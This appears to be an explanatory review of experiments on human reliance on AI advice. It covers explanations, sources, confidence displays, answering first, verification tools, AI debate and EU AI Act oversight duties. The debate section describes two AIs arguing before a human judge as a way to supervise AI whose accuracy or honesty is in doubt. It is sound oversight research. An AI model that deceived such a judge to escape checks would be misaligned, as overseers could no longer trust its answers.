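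A designer can recalibrate an AI using recent cases with known answers, but this works best when cases change slowly. A hospital might get a new scanner or see a new disease, and the AI could then misread the images with high confidence. If the AI decides cases alone when its confidence is high, nobody will check those images. People may also have information that the AI lacks, such as the patient's history.

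Experts could check a random sample of the cases the AI has decided. If it is right about 95% of the time, checking 400 cases measures its accuracy to within about two percentage points, although the sample could still miss a rare kind of failure. Similarly, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates how many expert evaluations are needed, for AI of different quality, to automate as much as possible while meeting the standards of human experts.

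Involving a person in every decision protects against such failures only if that person notices them. The fact-checkers spent the least time on statements where the AI was most confident, where an unexpected error would also be hardest to spot. In the first puzzle experiment, people who consulted the AI followed about four-fifths of its wrong answers. Having experts judge a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers may therefore catch more errors than having a person approve every decision.

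Accountability is a separate reason to involve people. A patient whose cancer was missed may want someone to explain the decision and answer for it, and the law may require a doctor to make it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky acknowledge that society may prefer people to make the final decision in some settings. Their results give an idea of how much accuracy would be lost, which was 2.6 points in the experiment with GPT-4o. A society could reasonably accept that loss for some decisions. It could also hold a hospital responsible for choosing which cases to automate and for checking the results, without asking a doctor to approve each case.

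People could also lose their skills if the AI does most of the work, and become less able to handle difficult cases or notice when the AI fails. These experiments were too short to measure this, and the four-week study of AI help with news items provides only weak evidence of it.

Involving a person in every decision might not prevent the loss, because someone who always sees the AI's answer first gets little practice working without it. People would get more practice if they decided some cases without seeing the AI's answer, which barely reduced the fact-checkers' accuracy on uncertain statements. But a trainee radiologist also needs to see plenty of normal X-rays, which an AI would be most likely to decide alone.

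## Presenting AI output so that people weigh it correctly

When a person makes the final decision, designers can still change how they present the AI's output. The AI might explain its answer, state its confidence or link to sources, or the software might hide the answer until the person has given their own. Researchers often judge these designs by how much people trust the AI or how often they follow its mistakes. But a design that leads people to follow fewer wrong answers may also lead them to follow fewer correct ones.

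A better test is whether people accept more of the AI's correct output and reject more of its wrong output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good use of AI similarly.

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. Anyone who rejects the AI's answer therefore gives the opposite one. At first, people accept 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The table shows three possible effects of a new measure.

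| Effect of the measure | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions right if the AI is right 80% of the time | Questions right if the AI is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 68 | 64 |
| People tell right from wrong better | 80% | 30% | 78 | 74 |
| People accept more of everything | 80% | 50% | 74 | 62 |
| People accept less of everything | 60% | 30% | 62 | 66 |

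Only the first kind of improvement helps regardless of how accurate the AI is. A test with only wrong answers, like the film questions, could not distinguish it from general scepticism, because acceptance of wrong answers falls to 30% in both cases. To produce the first kind of improvement, a measure has to give people information that differs between right and wrong answers, or make them use information they already have.

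### Explanations and sources

Explanations should help people judge AI answers, since a wrong answer should be harder to explain convincingly. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than people, so anything that made people follow it more would have looked helpful.

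On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw which words had led to the answer scored 88%. Explanations written by a person did no better. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there.

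Bansal and colleagues also tried having the AI present the case for the other answer whenever its confidence was low. People then followed the AI less in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is not enough to identify the right one.

LLMs' explanations are more fluent than the highlighted words in that experiment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an LLM that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with the LLM.

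| LLM's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people distinguish between the two. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant, although the 6-point rise alone was not.

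The best choice still depends on the LLM's accuracy. In this experiment, people got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If they responded the same way to a more accurate LLM, adding the explanation would improve their accuracy once the LLM was right more than about 57% of the time.

People were less likely to agree with a wrong LLM answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only about half.

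One reason may be that people don't read explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. For some of them, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to pick the wrong option, and 87% missed it.

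The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. People generally took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by always following the AI.

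Participants switched much more often when the explanation was a paragraph of text than when there was none. But among those with no experience of AI, people given the text switched almost as often when the suggestion was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). This was an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, but it is consistent with *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), which reports that an AI's verdicts on health claims changed people's beliefs as much with an implausible explanation as with none.

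These results suggest that reasons can protect people from a source's mistakes only if people examine the reasons and know enough to find the flaw. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were confident and right resisted false arguments best, and they probably met both conditions more often than people answering trivia questions.

### Asking for a judgement first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how they spread from medicine and aviation to AI tools.

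Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestion, in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

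The three devices reduced how often people followed a wrong suggestion about which ingredient to remove, from 64% to 48%. No device was clearly better than the others. But overall, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the devices and 56% without them.

Overall accuracy barely rose because people did worse on the questions where the AI was right. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on those questions and rose from 8% to 27% on the questions where the AI was wrong. People became better at telling good suggestions from bad, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss nearly cancelled the large gain. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time, the devices would make them less accurate. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, so the true threshold could be well above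 or below 80%.

Collins found a similar trade-off in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, whom he criticised for calling the use of AI advice a bias. They had tried giving people more time, especially when the AI was unsure. Judging from the published charts, each change that made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer correct ones, and accuracy hardly changed. Collins argues that people give AI too little weight more often than too much. In his reanalysis of another experiment, people allowed to change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made those forecasts worse on average.

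Answering first may also make people less willing to change their answers. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, each doubling of the time someone spent on their first choice was associated with 18% lower odds of switching to the AI's. People may have grown attached to a choice they had worked on, or those who thought for longer may have had better reasons for theirs. The researchers did not control how long people took, so they can't separate these explanations.

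Asking people for their own judgement first therefore seems most useful when they know enough to catch the AI's errors but currently follow too many of them. It looks like a poor choice for people who already give the AI too little weight, as the radiologists seem to have done.

### Stated confidence

Telling people how accurate an AI is overall made little difference in the experiment with photographs of faces. A confidence level for each answer could do more, because it can be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

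The probability that an LLM assigns to its own answer gives some indication of whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this probability with 301 readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The readers saw the answer with an explanation but not the model's probability. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of readers who saw the model's ordinary explanations were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

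The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They picked out the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers were better at judging which answers were right.

Their own answers did not become more accurate, though, because most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. Telling people that the model is unsure is more useful when they can look the answer up, ask an expert or leave the question unanswered.

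People rely much more on answers that sound confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". An LLM that hedged every answer would therefore make people reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

A confidence level can also be accurate on average without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. If an LLM gets 75 of 100 questions right and states 75% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to find the 25 wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. Most scores fall between 0.70 and 0.85, on a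 scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one example from the paper, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

Showing uncertainty in more detail does not make up for a weak signal. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions, half of which an LLM answered correctly. Participants saw the LLM's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word, or were shown no uncertainty.

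None of the displays made people more accurate. Colouring each word by its uncertainty made people agree more with both correct answers (from about 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from about 52% to 57%). The step-by-step display made people check less: they clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty information, and ran fewer web searches. Some may have treated a detailed account of the LLM's doubts as a substitute for checking its facts.

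The LLM in that experiment was often confident when it was wrong, and the researchers calculated its uncertainty differently for each display. The results are therefore better evidence against displays based on current methods than against showing uncertainty in general. In Bansal's experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence did better than the AI alone or people alone, but every group that had the AI saw its confidence, so the display may not have caused the improvement.

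### Verification tools and conversational style

People respond to the friendliness of a chatbot's prose, even though it doesn't indicate accuracy. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, tested this with 477 people who thought they were helping to try out a health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot one question and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

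One group of participants saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong, another could click a button to check it, and a third had to click the button before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those who had the choice did.

This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule. A warning that appears on every answer is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of a particular answer. A check should change it if the results tend to differ between right and wrong answers. For example, if a tool finds support for 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, someone who is 80% sure of an answer should become 92% sure when the tool finds support and 36% sure when it doesn't.

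But the chatbot's information was always false, so the experiment can't show whether people who checked a correct answer would have trusted it more. If some of the information had been correct, the chatty style might have made people accept more of that too. The best evidence on both correct and incorrect answers comes from the experiment with sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

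Even there, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. The test was also favourable to sources, because the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages. A link to a page that repeats the LLM's mistake or does not exist could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy to the majority who never click.

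### Two AIs debating before a human judge

People have difficulty checking an AI's answer when the question is beyond their expertise. AI safety researchers have proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges, hoping that each AI will expose the other's errors. The researchers see this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on claims about COVID-19 with 34 people who held mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources argued over a claim for three rounds, and the participant judging the claim could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

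| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over the single adviser was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

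Debate mainly protected beliefs that were already correct. Among judges who started out right and highly confident, 13% ended up wrong after a debate and 27% after hearing a single adviser. The gap was wider for those with low confidence (12% and 41%). Judges who started out wrong ended up right about as often either way. By the test used here, debate made people better at rejecting wrong arguments without clearly changing how often they accepted right ones.

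The single adviser was easy to beat, however, because it argued for the wrong side half the time. Judges' final accuracy was about 84% when it argued for the right side and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate with it than with debate. Debate is therefore most useful when people have reason to doubt the AI's accuracy or honesty, which is the situation its inventors designed it for.

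*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, and each participant judged only one. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

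People who saw a debate started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The final gap of 9 points between the two groups could also be due to chance, since the percentages imply only about 92 people in one group and 80 in the other. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by their confidence gave the best result, 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve the results.

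Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges answering alone.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets legal requirements for some of these design choices. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. The article usually doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers general questions.

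Companies that provide high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
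- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or overrule its output
- intervene or stop it

The article names overreliance but not the opposite error of neglecting correct output. The duties on understanding and interpretation cover neglect indirectly, since a doctor who gives a negative result half its proper weight has misinterpreted it. Ignoring a correct warning is also arguably a risk to health that oversight should reduce. But the remaining duties all concern trusting the system less, overruling it or switching it off. A company that followed the list closely could still have users who reject too much correct output.

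Article 14 also calls for awareness of overreliance but sets no standard for how often people should catch errors. A warning icon did not reduce trust in Liao and Sundar's experiment, so adding an on-screen warning to comply may not reduce overreliance. To find out whether a design works, a company would have to test users on both correct and wrong output, which the article does not explicitly require.

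Companies have time to do this because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in the areas the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Matching the measure to the failure

A designer first has to find out which mistake people are making, because correcting one can worsen another. The table lists the measure that best fits each mistake.

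| Failure | Measure to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| People accept wrong answers that they could look up | Reliable sources or a checking tool | Many people never use them |
| People accept wrong answers that they know enough to reject | Asking for their own answer first | They may also reject more correct answers |
| People cannot tell which answers are doubtful | Wording that matches the model's confidence | Helps only if they have somewhere else to turn |
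| People reject correct answers from an AI that knows more than they do | A clear explanation | They will also accept more wrong answers |
| People cannot check an AI that may be wrong or dishonest | A debate between two AIs | Takes longer, and a single reliable adviser may do better |

None of these measures has been shown to fix the double counting that the radiologists and Danish doctors seem to have done. Telling the doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result made almost no difference. One alternative is to record the doctor's own estimate and have software calculate how much the AI's result should change it. That would also correct the mistake of treating positive and negative results as equally informative. It would work only if the software had an estimate of how much the doctor's evidence overlapped with the AI's. None of the experiments described here tested this approach.

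The evidence for every measure in the table comes from online experiments, mostly with small payments and little at stake. The participants were members of the public, not professionals using a tool at work, and most used the AI for less than an hour. A radiologist who has to click a button before seeing each prediction may soon do it without thinking. On the other hand, someone deciding about their own cancer treatment has far more reason to open a source than a participant answering a question about Brazil.
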